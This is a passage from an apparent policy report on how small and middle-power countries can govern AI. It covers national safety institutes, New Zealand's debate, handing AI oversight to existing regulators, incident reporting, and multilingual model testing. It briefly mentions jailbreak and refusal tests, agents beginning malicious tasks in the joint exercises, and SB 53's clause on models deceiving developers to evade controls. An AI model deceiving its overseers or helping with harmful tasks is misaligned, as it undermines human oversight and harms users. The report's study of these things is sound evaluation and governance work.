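| Public information | Partly | Yes, for most content | Only in an emergency | No | Share material, issue urgent warnings at home |

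Dangerous-capability tests are the clearest case for relying on institutes abroad. Instructions for growing a pathogen work the same way in every country, and few countries have the specialists to judge them. But the American centre has stopped publishing its reports, and no institute publishes everything it finds, so a country that relies on others will sometimes have no results to use. It could not test unreleased models itself, because it would lack access to them.

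The position is almost reversed for language tests. Galdon Clavell and Magaard note that standard test sets exist mostly in English and a few other widely used languages, and are limited or missing for most African languages and the regional varieties of Spanish and Portuguese. A model can therefore pass every available test and still give a farmer bad advice in the only language the farmer speaks. Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda could share the cost of a Swahili test, but a country whose main language is spoken only within its borders has no partner to share the cost with.

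A body that checks government AI needs legal power, mainly to get access to the systems. Amnesty International tried to audit a system in the Indian state of Telangana that links people's records across government databases, but it could not get access and had to publish its method and human rights findings instead. The body also needs a duty to publish its findings. Eticas delivered its audit of the child-welfare model in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned the audit never released it.

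Assessment work can be done on a small scale. Between 2022 and 2026, Eticas and the German development agency GIZ assessed thirteen systems in sub-Saharan Africa and the Asia-Pacific region, including a landslide warning system in Rwanda and a chatbot for government services in Kenya. Small teams carried out light reviews rather than full audits, and in each system they found problems that the developers could fix. For a Ugandan model that estimates coffee yields from photographs, their advice included balancing the numbers of men and women in the training data and removing farmers' identities before releasing any records. Such changes are easy to make early on. The method is public, so a national audit office could start from it.

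Ministers need domestic advisers because a foreign institute advises its own government, whose interests may differ. The *International AI Safety Report* gives everyone the same facts about what models can do, but it can't settle whether a finance minister should let the tax office use one.

### Is a national institute worth having?

The rule sends most frontier testing abroad, which advocates of national institutes consider a mistake. The Strategist's *As tensions grow, an Australian AI safety institute is a no-brainer* (2025) made their case in Australia seven months before the government announced one. It argues that an institute gives a country a say in international discussions and makes it less dependent on others for technical knowledge, a kind of dependence that states have used as leverage in other areas of security. The article also says that Australia had promised in Seoul to create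 an institute, but the Seoul texts left room for other kinds of body.

The argument that a country shouldn't depend on others is better, and the White House request that shut British testers out for 17 days gives it some support. But the episode also weakens the case for building an institute, because Britain's has the largest known budget and still lost access. Countries can get a seat in international discussions without an institute. Kenya got one with an envoy's office, and several countries with no institute have experts on the panel of the *International AI Safety Report*.

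Despite these objections, a country still needs some expertise of its own. It can rely on foreign tests only if someone at home can read them and notice that a test covered an older version of the model, or that every question was in English. That takes perhaps two or three skilled people, whom a government can place in an existing agency. This seems to be the right starting point for most countries, and a separate institute can wait until the team has more work than it can handle.

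Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, thinks that governments outside the United States and China have misjudged their position. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) sets out his reasoning. The EU's AI Act was the leading attempt to regulate frontier developers from abroad, but it has been repeatedly delayed, and the political climate makes its enforcement fragile. International agreements cannot bind an American government that treats control over its own AI industry as a strategic necessity. Foreign rules for technology companies once succeeded partly because few politicians were paying attention, which is no longer the case. Leicht concludes that these states should concentrate on how people and organisations within their borders deploy AI.

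Schwab and colleagues reply that a model acquires its dangerous abilities in training and passes them on to every system built on it. Because one model serves many purposes, nobody can see those abilities by inspecting a single application. A regulator who checks only a bank's chatbot, for example, will learn whether it misleads customers but not whether the same model helps someone break into the bank.

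Leicht's argument doesn't require a country to ignore models altogether. He objects to regulation meant to constrain frontier developers, and most AI safety institutes have no regulatory powers. A small team that tests models and tells hospitals which ones to avoid would be governing deployment, as he recommends. His argument is therefore a strong reason for a small country not to spend political effort on a national frontier AI law, but very little reason not to employ people who understand the models.

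Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that the new institutes study what frontier models might do, while almost nobody examines the systems that already allocate welfare, health care and farm credit in the Global South (Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia). They found fewer than twenty published independent audits and assessments of deployed systems there in a decade, and no full published audit for sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean. They think lack of money is a bigger obstacle than lack of skill, because capacity grows where someone pays for it. They want funders to make independent evaluation a condition of every grant or loan, and add that the same condition would work in a procurement contract or a national budget.

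Eticas would gain from such a rule, since it sells audits, and Galdon Clavell is president of an international association of algorithmic auditors. The count also depends on what one accepts as an audit, but even twice as many would equal less than a fifth of the 234 known systems in Latin America alone. The reply from Schwab and colleagues applies here too, because an audit of deployed systems will not catch a threat from a model nobody in the country has deployed. But a poor government has to choose what to do first, and here the sorting rule favours Galdon Clavell and Magaard, because Britain may publish a test of whether a model assists with biological weapons but will not publish an audit of another country's child-welfare system.

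A country that relies wholly on foreign tests will also get answers to the questions other people thought important, which may not be its own. The African Union's 2024 AI strategy, for example, counts electronic waste, pressure on water supplies and the erosion of local knowledge among the main risks of AI. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) argues that Western governments and companies set the terms of AI governance, and that international frameworks gain momentum without most of the countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania. According to Schwab and colleagues, eleven states from outside the Council of Europe helped to negotiate its AI treaty, but none of them was African. Cameroon and Ghana became observers on the Council's AI committee only in 2025, after the text was final.

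National institutes probably would not correct this. Okolo and Raji cite an estimate that 42 percent of top-tier AI research talent moves abroad, so a new institute in a low-income country would recruit from a group that is already leaving. They see more promise in national and regional strategies. A shared regional institute would let several countries draw on the same scarce staff. A government can also gain influence by contributing something that others lack. Results from a well-made test in Hausa or Quechua would probably earn a country more attention in a technical meeting than another opinion on frontier risk.

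### New Zealand

New Zealand, a rich, English-speaking democracy with good universities, still had no AI safety institute at the end of November 2026. Its government had considered the subject and chosen other priorities. According to the business ministry's *New Zealand's Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (MBIE, 2025), the country had been the only OECD member without an AI strategy. The document focuses on increasing adoption, especially among smaller firms. Large firms were taking up AI quickly, but 68 percent of small and medium-sized ones had no plans to evaluate it or invest in it. The ministry promised a "light-touch and principles-based" approach that relies on existing privacy, consumer and human rights law, with updates where new risks appear.

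MBIE's *Concepts selected for AI Research Platform* (2025) announced up to NZ$70 million in government research funding over seven years and a shortlist of five concepts, chosen from more than 100. The five cover AI agents, film and other creative work, autonomous vehicles and sensors, farming and forestry, and machines that operate outdoors. The closest to safety research is the AI agents concept, led by the University of Auckland, which would include large simulations to test whether agents are reliable and fit New Zealand values. The plans also include an "AI institute", but its purpose, according to MBIE's *Call for Proposals for the Artificial Intelligence Research Platform*, is to create high-tech firms.

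The ministry expected the platform to start in July 2026. In mid-August the body in charge was still working to "formally assess opportunities" in AI, according to the New Zealand Government's *Permanent Chair appointed to New Zealand Institute of Advanced Technology* (2026). When that body opened a few days later, the New Zealand Government's *New Zealand Institute for Advanced Technology launches in Auckland* (2026) reported only that its AI work was progressing. The platform would cost up to NZ$10 million a year, roughly as much as Canada's whole institute, so New Zealand could evidently afford a small institute.

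Pressure for more AI oversight in New Zealand grew during 2026. In July the Australian prime minister announced an Office of AI in his own department, separate from Australia's AI safety institute. Andrew Lensen, an AI lecturer in Wellington, said in The Spinoff's *If AI is about to upend everything, where’s all the AI policy?* (2026) that copying the office would be an "easy win that doesn't cost a lot". Gehan Gunasekara, who teaches privacy law in Auckland, cited as a precedent New Zealand's privacy commissioner, created in 1991, two years before the privacy rules took effect. *New Zealand academics call for AI office as fears grow* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that by September other academics in computing and law were also asking for an office or institute. Barraclough's first priority was public understanding, followed by national coordination and work on technical standards.

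The campaigners did not all want the same kind of body. In *Should we put the brakes on AI?* (Tribe, 2026), Lensen described an institute that would "oversee and govern" the use of AI in New Zealand, which is closer to a regulator than to the Australian institute he gave as a model. An Office of AI coordinates ministries. Neither would necessarily test models, so a government that set up one of them could still have no testers a few years later.

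The question then became an election issue in New Zealand. The New Zealand Labour Party's *Election 2026* (2026) promised an Office of AI with a senior minister accountable for it, though the party's technology spokesperson could not say what the plan would cost. The Greens wanted an office that would grow into an independent commission, along with public registers of government AI and audits of high-risk algorithms. National, the largest party in government, wanted to spread the work across departments, with no separate AI office or safety agency, according to News Wire's *AI policy in New Zealand's 2026 election, party by party* (2026), which relays an RNZ interview. National's coalition partner ACT wanted someone in government to watch developments overseas.

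New Zealand's election on 7 November left the ruling coalition without a majority. Reuters' *New Zealand’s ruling coalition falls short of majority in election final count* (2026) reported on 27 November that the prime minister, Christopher Luxon, would need the centrist Opportunity Party to stay in power. The party has five conditions for joining a coalition, on prices, political reform, health, oceans and climate. None is about AI, so the party is unlikely to require a new office in return for its support.

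The sorting rule would give New Zealand fewer safety functions of its own than most of the campaigners want, but more than National has offered. The country can rely on Australian and British results for dangerous capabilities, and it can use most foreign tests unchanged because its main language is English. It would need its own tests in te reo Māori, because no foreign institute is likely to test models in that language. The skills exist in New Zealand, where the Māori media organisation Te Hiku Media has built a model that transcribes te reo with 92 percent accuracy. The most urgent need is for checks on government AI. The finance minister plans to cut another 8,700 public service jobs and hopes that AI will make up for some of them, so agencies may soon hand work to systems that nobody outside the agency has examined.

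## Giving the work to bodies that already exist

Most governments that have begun to govern general-purpose AI have handed the work to existing ministries and regulators. The best evidence is the August 2026 mapping by Schwab and colleagues, which covers twenty jurisdictions with no frontier developer of their own, including the EU, India, Brazil, Kenya and Peru.

### Old bodies, new duties

Five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and regulators' websites in June and July 2026, and worked only from the primary texts. They divided each text into provisions, usually one per section, and recorded who has the duty, how strong the wording is and whether the text is binding. They used an AI model to help find and code the provisions, and checked each one themselves. When a completed search found no provision of a given kind, they recorded a "confirmed absence". Ordinary lists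 of AI policies don't record absences, so a reader can't tell whether a country has no reporting duty or nobody checked. The dataset holds 382 provisions and 205 confirmed absences.

The texts mention 144 bodies with some role in governing general-purpose AI. Nearly four in five existed before they had that role, and 29 of these older bodies have never received a formal AI mandate. Only nine are dedicated AI regulators. About half of the 144 have enforcement powers, and most of those are older bodies. Of the 31 bodies that governments created specifically for AI, only four have enforcement powers, and one of those four has only been proposed, in a Kenyan bill.

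The mapping is less encouraging about testing. Of its 136 provisions on evaluating AI or verifying claims about it, six are in binding law. Only two of those apply to the company that built a model, one in the EU's AI Act and one in South Korea's framework law. Ninety of the 136 provide for self-assessment, while thirty allow for an independent assessor.

Schwab and colleagues studied documents, so they recorded the powers each body has on paper but not its staff, budget or technical skill, and they could not observe whether anyone sends reports or acts on them. A body can have more influence in practice than its written powers suggest. A Japanese expert told them that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", and in Chile a mere recommendation from the consumer agency led commercial chatbots to identify themselves as AI. Influence can also be weaker than the text implies, as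 the Brazilian case below suggests. The twenty jurisdictions are not a random sample, and most are large or rich, so the proportions may not hold for a small, poor country.

### Choosing a host body

Each type of host body tends to notice the harms it already deals with. Legal powers differ between countries, so the table below is a guide to what to look for in each country's statutes.

| Host body | Powers | Skills and contacts | Tends to overlook | Used in |
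|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity agency | Often can require incident notices | Duty desk, forensics, foreign counterparts | Harm without an attacker, such as bad medical advice | India |
| Standards or measurement institute | Few, mainly accrediting laboratories | Test design, industry committees | Urgent questions and harms that are hard to measure | Canada |
| Financial supervisor | Licences, inspections, penalties | Risk models, regular contact with banks | Everyone it does not license | UAE, South Korea, Israel |
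| Data protection authority | Access to records, orders to stop processing | Legal analysis, complaints from the public | Harm without personal data, such as help with hacking | Dubai's financial centre |
| Telecoms regulator | Licences, often blocking of numbers or services | Network engineers, operators | AI inside hospitals and ministries | Singapore |
| Public university | None | Researchers, local languages, freedom to publish | Systems it cannot get access to | Argentina |

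India took the quickest route by extending an existing reporting rule. Organisations there already had to report cyber incidents to CERT-In, the national computer emergency response team, within six hours, and the team's guidelines now include AI-assisted attacks among the incidents they must report. Poland's NASK, a state research institute, runs a national response team and also builds AI models, so one host can fill two rows of the table.

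Only two of the 144 bodies in the mapping are standards bodies. This looks like a missed opportunity, because much of an AI safety institute's work is measurement. Schwab and colleagues report that Canada's National Research Council recently advertised for a frontier-model evaluation function.

In the Dubai International Financial Centre, a free zone with its own commercial law, the data protection commissioner already had the power to accredit certification bodies. The zone's 2026 framework builds on this power to have third parties certify AI systems that process personal data. The framework supports two conditional bans from 2023, the only binding provisions that the mapping records anywhere in the UAE.

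Telecoms regulators are a natural choice where cloned-voice scams are the main worry. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, which regulates telecoms and media, issued the country's governance framework for generative AI in 2024. The framework recommends that firms report incidents above a severity threshold but does not set the threshold. In Germany, the network regulator lends staff to the nucleus.

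Universities can do good work from outside. To audit a system that predicted teenage pregnancies in the Argentine province of Salta, a laboratory at the University of Buenos Aires reconstructed its published method and found contaminated training data and a biased database. In Chile, GobLab at Adolfo Ibáñez University has assessed more than a dozen public-sector models since 2021, together with the agencies that run them. Unlike a court, though, a university can't compel anyone to hand over records. In a 2022 constitutional case in Buenos Aires, which Galdon Clavell and Magaard also describe, court-ordered examinations showed that the city's facial recognition system had run searches on more than 15,000 people who weren't on the fugitive list it was legally limited to. Researchers without a court order would probably never have seen the records of those searches.

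A government can start with the harm it ranks highest among its risks and pick the body that already has power over the organisations involved. If no single harm stands out, the cybersecurity agency is probably the best body to handle incidents and a university the best to run tests. A country that will only ever test released models has much less reason to worry about the usual objection to putting testers inside a regulator, which is that developers won't show it unreleased models.

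### Brazil's courts

Brazil's National Council of Justice (CNJ), which oversees court administration, has the most complete sectoral rules in the mapping. Its *Resolução nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (2025) requires each court to classify its AI systems as high or low risk and enter them in a national registry called Sinapses. High-risk systems need an impact assessment with public conclusions. The resolution forbids some uses, such as justifying a ruling by predicting from a person's traits whether they will reoffend. If a court can't remove a discriminatory bias from a system, it must shut the system down.

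Courts must also report every adverse event involving AI to a national committee within 72 hours of identifying it, and describe the incident, its causes and the measures taken. An adverse event is one that harms the system's operation, data security or the service. The committee can change a system's risk rating, order audits, and refer problems to the body with power to act.

Schwab and colleagues count this as one of only three reporting provisions in their sample with both a deadline and a consequence. The consequence is mild. The committee may recommend corrections after a report and can set a deadline for fixing a breach, but its monitoring is explicitly not disciplinary, and a judge who ignores the reporting rule faces no stated penalty. That may be deliberate, since people report more readily when they don't fear punishment.

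The committee's minutes from 7 November 2025, about four months after the rules took effect, show that few courts were using Sinapses (CNJ's *Ata N. 2395889* (2025)). Members agreed to find out why and to rethink the registry's purpose. The committee had just written to the courts to ask which AI projects they had, with ten days to reply, and was still planning its own rules of procedure. Members did not discuss adverse events at the meeting. The minutes of one early meeting can't prove that nobody was reporting, and courts had until the following March to bring existing systems into line. But the committee didn't yet know which systems the courts were using, so it was unlikely to hear about most of their failures.

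### The UAE's central bank

The Central Bank of the UAE (CBUAE) chose guidance instead of binding rules. It published a note on AI for licensed financial institutions on 11 February 2026, according to Out-Law's *UAE Central Bank publishes responsible AI guidance for financial sector*. CBUAE (2026) announced the note twelve days later and described its aim as a clear framework for safe and responsible use. The National's *UAE Central Bank issues new guidelines on the use of AI* (2026) reports that institutions should adopt a documented governance framework for AI. They may not use AI for manipulative sales, and Gulf News' *8 ways new AI rules will change how you bank* adds that they remain responsible when an outside vendor supplies the AI. The note also calls for yearly cybersecurity reviews of AI vendors by qualified outsiders.

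Holding banks responsible for their vendors is the most useful part for other countries. A central bank can't inspect an American developer, but it can ask a local bank how it knows that the developer's model is safe. The local bank then has to get an answer from its supplier or choose another supplier.

The note isn't legally binding, but the law firm Hadef & Partners, in *AI in Banking & Finance in the UAE 2026* (2026), reads it as a clear signal of what supervisors will expect from boards and senior managers. An expert review for the mapping went further, concluding that the note works like hard law because an institution that ignores it risks its licence. Schwab and colleagues found the same pattern across financial supervision, where guidance gets its force from a relationship between supervisors and institutions that long predates AI. The same note would not have that force if a ministry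 published it for the general public.

### The inherited limit

A duty added to an existing regime usually applies only to the events that regime was built to cover, such as fraud. Suppose a bank's credit model, after an update, starts rejecting thousands of farmers who would have repaid their loans. Nobody has stolen anything, no personal data has leaked and the service hasn't gone down. The bank could comply with every fraud, privacy and outage rule without telling anyone, and the farmers would have no way of knowing that the fault was in the model.

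Some authorities have adapted their reporting triggers to cover AI. Israel's anti-money-laundering authority tells institutions to file a report when they suspect that someone has used generative AI or deepfakes, which also lets the authority identify the AI cases later. Under South Korea's guidelines, financial companies should report an AI incident that could grow into a risk to the whole financial system, even if it has not happened yet. The Korean wording covers more, but the guidelines are voluntary and set no penalty.

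Neither change helps with organisations outside the regime. A bank supervisor with an excellent AI rule has no authority over clinics, so a country that relies on host bodies needs several of them.

### The unit that connects them

Several hosts can each miss a problem that would be obvious to anyone who saw all their reports. If a supplier updates a model and chatbots fail at a bank, a clinic and a tax office in the same week, three authorities may each record one minor fault. A small coordinating unit could combine such reports, but Schwab and colleagues found no body with that job in any of the twenty jurisdictions they studied.

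Four or five full-time people would probably be enough: someone senior enough to call the head of an agency, one or two who can test a model, a lawyer, and someone to keep the incident log. The Brazilian committee is the closest example, but it is a different kind of body. It began with 14 full members and 13 alternates, before CNJ's *Resolução nº 674, de 25 de março de 2026* (2026) changed the membership rules. Judges and council officials vote, while lawyers, prosecutors, public defenders and civil society representatives may speak but not vote. This is a good way to hear from the people a system affects, but the committee left three weeks between its November 2025 meetings, which is far too long in an emergency. A national unit would look more like the three support staff who attended the first of those meetings than like the committee itself.

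The unit should report to one named senior official, preferably in the prime minister's or president's office. A digital ministry knows the subject better, but it usually also has the job of promoting AI, and a unit inside it would have to bring bad news to the people responsible for adoption. The drawback of the centre is that a new leader may reorganise it or lose interest. A written mandate gives some protection, and two pages are enough if they settle the following points:

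- who leads the unit, and who stands in when that person is away
- which bodies must answer its questions, and within how many days
- what those bodies may share despite banking secrecy and privacy law
- who decides when two authorities both claim a case, or both refuse it
- how many posts the unit has and which budget pays for them
- what it must publish each year

Rules on sharing information are easy to overlook and can be the hardest to fix. The law often bars financial supervisors from passing a bank's information to other agencies, so without an exception the unit could first learn of an incident at a bank from news reports.

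### Handling an incident

The mapping found that arrangements were thinnest for serious-incident reporting, with 27 provisions counted as working and 78 confirmed absences (one country can account for several). Six of the 27 provide for systems that don't operate yet. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no reporting duty of their own, although EU law supplies one in France and Germany. A complete duty specifies who receives the report, what event triggers it, a deadline, and a consequence for failing to report. Nineteen of the 27 provisions specify no consequence.

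Suppose a clinic's chatbot runs on a foreign model. After the supplier updates the model, the chatbot starts giving wrong doses in the local language, and a nurse notices.

The clinic should have the duty to report incidents. The developer knows more about the model, but a small country can rarely compel it to report. Outside the EU, none of the mapped jurisdictions has a binding rule in force that requires providers to report serious AI incidents. The nurse and the patients also need a way to report directly. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3 percent of the incidents.

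The government also has to decide whether the clinic must report an error that the nurse caught before any patient took the drug. The EU's definition of a serious incident covers only harm that has occurred. California's SB 53 goes a little further for frontier developers by including cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk fields track near misses systematically, while AI has no widely adopted system for doing so. India's planned incident database would carry no threat of penalties, which seems the right approach to near misses everywhere, because the only witness is often the person who made the mistake.

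The clinic needs one address where it can report any kind of harm, so that it doesn't have to work out whether a wrong dose is a matter for the health regulator, the consumer agency or the privacy commissioner.

*How fast.* Existing deadlines run from hours to weeks.

| Rule | Who reports | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Provider | National authority, or the AI Office for some providers | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise |
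| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Provider | AI Office | "Without undue delay" |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developer | State emergency office, or another suitable authority if lives are at imminent risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
| India's CERT-In guidelines | Organisations with a cyber incident | CERT-In | 6 hours |
| Brazil's court rules | Courts | National committee | 72 hours |
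| South Korea's financial guidelines | Financial companies | Financial supervisor | "Immediately" |

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes reporting deadlines from 24 hours for the most severe incidents to 15 days for the mildest. Having a fixed deadline matters more than its exact length, because without one no report can be considered late. Brazil's courts have to explain the causes within 72 hours, but a clinic may need weeks to learn why a model changed its answers, so it also makes sense to split the report in two. The clinic could send a few lines within a day and the explanation later.

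Under the EU's AI Act, the provider investigates its own product. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that the provider of an AI system has no specific duty to report what it found. The Act explicitly requires authorities to respond, for example with a recall, only after serious incidents with high-risk systems, and it leaves action on models to the European Commission's discretion. When a clinic's chatbot goes wrong, a small country can do better at little cost if the clinic and its supplier investigate first, the health regulator receives their findings, and a university team tries to reproduce the fault. All of them need records of what the chatbot was asked, what it answered and which version was running, so the clinic's contract should require the supplier to keep these records from the start.

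The public warning should come from the authority that already speaks to the people at risk, which in this case is the health regulator. If the fault affects several sectors, the coordinating unit should issue it instead. A named person has to have the power to issue the warning before the investigation ends, because waiting for certainty about the cause could expose more patients to wrong doses.

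### Adding AI to an emergency team's intake

A national computer emergency response team already takes reports at all hours and knows how to handle confidential information. It could add AI incidents to its work as follows:

1. Add a question to the existing form asking whether an AI system was involved. If so, ask for the product, supplier and model version, what the system was allowed to do, how many people it affected, and whether it is still running.
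2. Tell the person reporting to save the conversations and logs before anyone restarts or updates the system.
3. Grade the report by severity and send it the same day to the regulator with power over the organisation, with a copy to the coordinating unit.
4. Ask the developer, and a foreign AI safety institute if one will help, whether others have seen the same fault.
5. Compare all reports every month by model and supplier.
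6. Tell the person who reported what happened, and publish the number of reports and the lessons.

The team will be good at the first two steps and worse at the third, because its staff know how to rank a network intrusion but not a wrongly refused pension. A short list of graded examples, written with the other regulators, would help. The team should also make sure that cases involving no security problem reach someone who can resolve them, rather than try to resolve them itself.

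### Signs that it isn't working

An outsider can check most of this without special access, starting by asking for the name of the person responsible. If three agencies each suggest calling one of the others, none of them is responsible. Of the 127 bans on AI uses, abilities or outcomes in the mapping, 56 percent do not specify who would notice a breach.

It is harder to spot when reports reach nobody, because the form on the website looks the same either way. Sending a test report on a Friday evening will show whether anyone reads it. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) grades reporting arrangements on whether there is an official channel, a legal duty, and published records since 2024 of authorities receiving or handling specific incidents. The records are the most telling criterion, because a government can create a channel just by announcing it but can't easily produce records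 of cases it never handled.

The budget shows whether a regulator has been given staff for its new duties. If a decree gives it five new tasks and the next budget funds no new posts, the tasks will go to people who already have full-time jobs. An official count of zero incidents is also suspect. In a country where banks and ministries use AI every day, a year without a report most likely means that people don't know about the reporting channel or are afraid to use it. A few telephone calls to large users would show which.

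## Testing models with shared tools and other countries' results

A team of two to five people can find out whether a released model gives harmful answers in the national language, whether a ministry's chatbot follows its instructions, and whether an update has made either worse. The team needs a paid account with the developer or a model it can download, a few hundred well-chosen prompts, and fluent speakers of the language.

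A small team normally can't test unreleased models or test whether a model helps someone grow a pathogen. It also has too few volunteers and too little time for uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without a model. For all of these, it has to use other countries' findings and judge which apply at home.

### One evaluation in order

Suppose a consumer agency wants to offer a chatbot that runs on a foreign model, and asks the team whether the model is as safe in the national language as in English. Because "safe" is too vague to test, the team can measure how often the model helps with fraud, violence or the theft of personal data in each language. Before the team writes any prompts, the agency should say which result would change its plans, because once it sees the results it will be tempted to pick a threshold its product passes. For example, it might decide to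 launch only in English if the rate of harmful help is more than three percentage points higher in the national language.

Public test sets contain thousands of ready-made prompts. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's July 2026 guide for new evaluators, recommends surveying the public sets first and reading some of the questions. Some sets no longer distinguish between the best models, which all score near the top. A set may also have been in a model's training data, which inflates the model's score. A team can avoid this by writing its own prompts and keeping them private.

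*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) concludes that evaluators should adapt prompts to each culture as well as translate them. When Canadian evaluators prepared Cantonese prompts for a joint exercise, one prompt was meant to tempt the model into infringing the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. That copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so a helpful answer did no harm. Similarly, a scam prompt for Tanzania should probably mention mobile money rather than an American cheque. A second native speaker should check that the original and adapted prompts ask for the same thing. Some prompts should also be harmless, because otherwise a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score.

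The team should run a handful of prompts first to catch mistakes. The Network suggests dividing the prompts into three sets: two to five for exploring, 70 to 80 percent for adjusting the instructions and settings, and 20 to 30 percent that nobody looks at until the final run. If evaluators adjust the settings on the same prompts they use for the result, the score may hold only for those prompts. The split is difficult for a small team, since a set of 500 leaves at most 150 for the final run. If the agency only wants to know what an ordinary user would see, the team can leave the settings alone and use nearly all the prompts for the result.

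For each run, the team should keep every answer and record the date, the settings, the exact model version and the company hosting it. Models offered under the same name can differ in quality between hosts, for instance because one host compresses the model to save money. Answers also vary from run to run, even with the randomness setting at zero, so it helps to repeat each prompt if the budget allows.

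Graders need written rules with examples of borderline answers, especially answers that open with a warning and then give the harmful help. Two people should mark each answer without seeing each other's marks, and a third should settle disagreements. A second AI model can apply the same rules to thousands of answers in minutes, but the team has to compare its marks with people's on a representative sample.

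High agreement between machine and people can be misleading. If 5 percent of the answers are unsafe, a grader that marks everything safe agrees with people 95 percent of the time but misses every unsafe answer. The team should count the unsafe answers that the machine missed separately from the safe ones it flagged. It can also use the sample that people graded to correct the machine's result. If the machine marks 9 percent of all answers unsafe, but in the sample it marks 8 percent unsafe where people mark 12, its figure is about four points too low, and 13 percent is a better estimate. Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. The correction is only as precise as the sample behind it, so a few dozen answers aren't enough.

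The agency needs a report, preferably one page long, that gives the rate in each language, the uncertainty, a few typical failures and a list of what the team did not test. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* records that the Network's members agree on describing each evaluation separately, in enough detail for others to repeat it, and on making the main findings clear to non-specialists. According to AISI, Canada's institute favours publishing a test's purpose and method but withholding hazardous test data and details of successful jailbreaks.

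### The free tools and what the guide leaves out

The British institute's Inspect and Singapore's Project Moonshot both send prompts to a model, handle errors, grade the responses and store the logs, and both come with many public test sets. They are free and open source, and the Network named them as suitable in its July 2026 guide. Inspect suits a team with a programmer, who writes each test as a short Python program. Moonshot also has a web interface, so a lawyer or linguist can run a ready-made test. Moonshot's public code repository includes the prompts from the Network's language exercise, so a team working in French, Kiswahili or Malay can build on them.

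AI Verify is an older Singaporean toolkit, first released in 2022 for conventional models that sort or score, such as one that rates loan applicants. It is unsuitable for testing a chatbot's answers but could help test some of the scoring systems governments already use. In 2026, the AI Verify Foundation, which hosts Moonshot, and Singapore's media regulator also published a starter kit for testing finished applications that use language models. A ministry checking its own chatbot may find the starter kit more useful than the Network's guide, which is about models rather than applications.

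The guide also leaves out red-teaming, tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests, tests of AI agents, and how to write new tests and interpret results. It covers automated tests that use existing question sets, mostly tests of what a model can do. The consumer agency's test is a refusal test with adapted prompts, so the guide helps the team run it and keep records but doesn't help much with designing it. The Network says it hasn't settled what evaluators with few resources should do first. France's institute suggests starting with a light test and going deeper only if that finds something.

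### The joint testing exercises

The joint testing exercises are more helpful for designing tests in several languages. According to the AI Security Institute, the Network ran the first two in November 2024 and February 2025. It published the results of a third in July 2025 (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). Full reports on the second and third exercises came out in January 2026. Every member of the Network except the United States took part in both.

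| | Second exercise, on languages | Third exercise, on agents |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Chat answers to harmful requests and jailbreaks | Fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with a separate part on cybersecurity |
| Languages | Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu | English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin, Telugu |
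| Models | Mistral Large and Gemma 2, both with published weights | One larger closed model and one smaller open one, unnamed |
| Size | Up to 699 prompts per language, over 6,000 newly translated | 156 tasks per language |
| Graders | People, compared with one machine grader | People, compared with two machine graders |
| Average result | 85.1 and 73.7 percent of answers acceptable | About 46 and 23 percent of tasks passed |
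| Machine and people disagreed | On 18.9 percent of answers in Japanese, the highest rate, and over 5 percent in six of the ten languages | On 15 to 36 percent of tasks for one grader and 23 to 41 percent for the other, depending on the language |

In the language exercise, Singapore's institute ran the tests and the partners graded the answers in their own languages. The models did slightly worse in most other languages than in English. They were weakest against jailbreaks, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time. On privacy, however, the models did 8 and 14 points worse in English than in their best other language.

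Both models date from 2024, so the rates are weak evidence about the models people use now. The findings on grading are more likely to still apply. Vij and colleagues found that the machine grader most often went wrong when the model began with a warning and then helped anyway. In one prompt, the user asked whether they could run a DNA test on a named person's hair. The model explained what such a test would need and recommended legal advice. The machine grader accepted this answer because of the warnings, while the human grader thought the detail amounted to encouragement.

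In the third exercise, the models acted as agents that could read files, send messages or move money through simulated tools. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports low pass rates, which partly reflect incompetence. On harmless tasks, an agent failed if it refused or couldn't work the tools, and in English about 30 percent of these tasks ended in such execution failures. With 156 tasks per language, a pass rate of 46 percent is uncertain by about 8 points either way, so small gaps between languages aren't evidence of a real difference.

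The machine graders were usually more lenient than human graders, although in Mandarin both were stricter. Some agents began a malicious task and then stopped to ask the user a question. People failed them for starting, but a machine grader sometimes passed them because they hadn't finished. A country that relies on a machine grader alone is therefore more likely to underestimate a problem than to exaggerate it.

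Some countries with little capacity also contributed. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks and the simulated tools for them. Australia joined the language exercise before it had an institute, and drew on a government research agency, a university and three private groups, according to its Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). A government without an institute could copy Australia's approach if an official has the authority to coordinate and pay the experts.

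### A worked example

This example uses invented figures. The consumer agency's team puts 500 prompts to a model in English and the same 500 in the national language. The graders find 25 unsafe answers in English (5 percent) and 60 in the national language (12 percent).

Another 500 prompts of the same type would have given slightly different rates. The standard error estimates how much a rate varies by chance:

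SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

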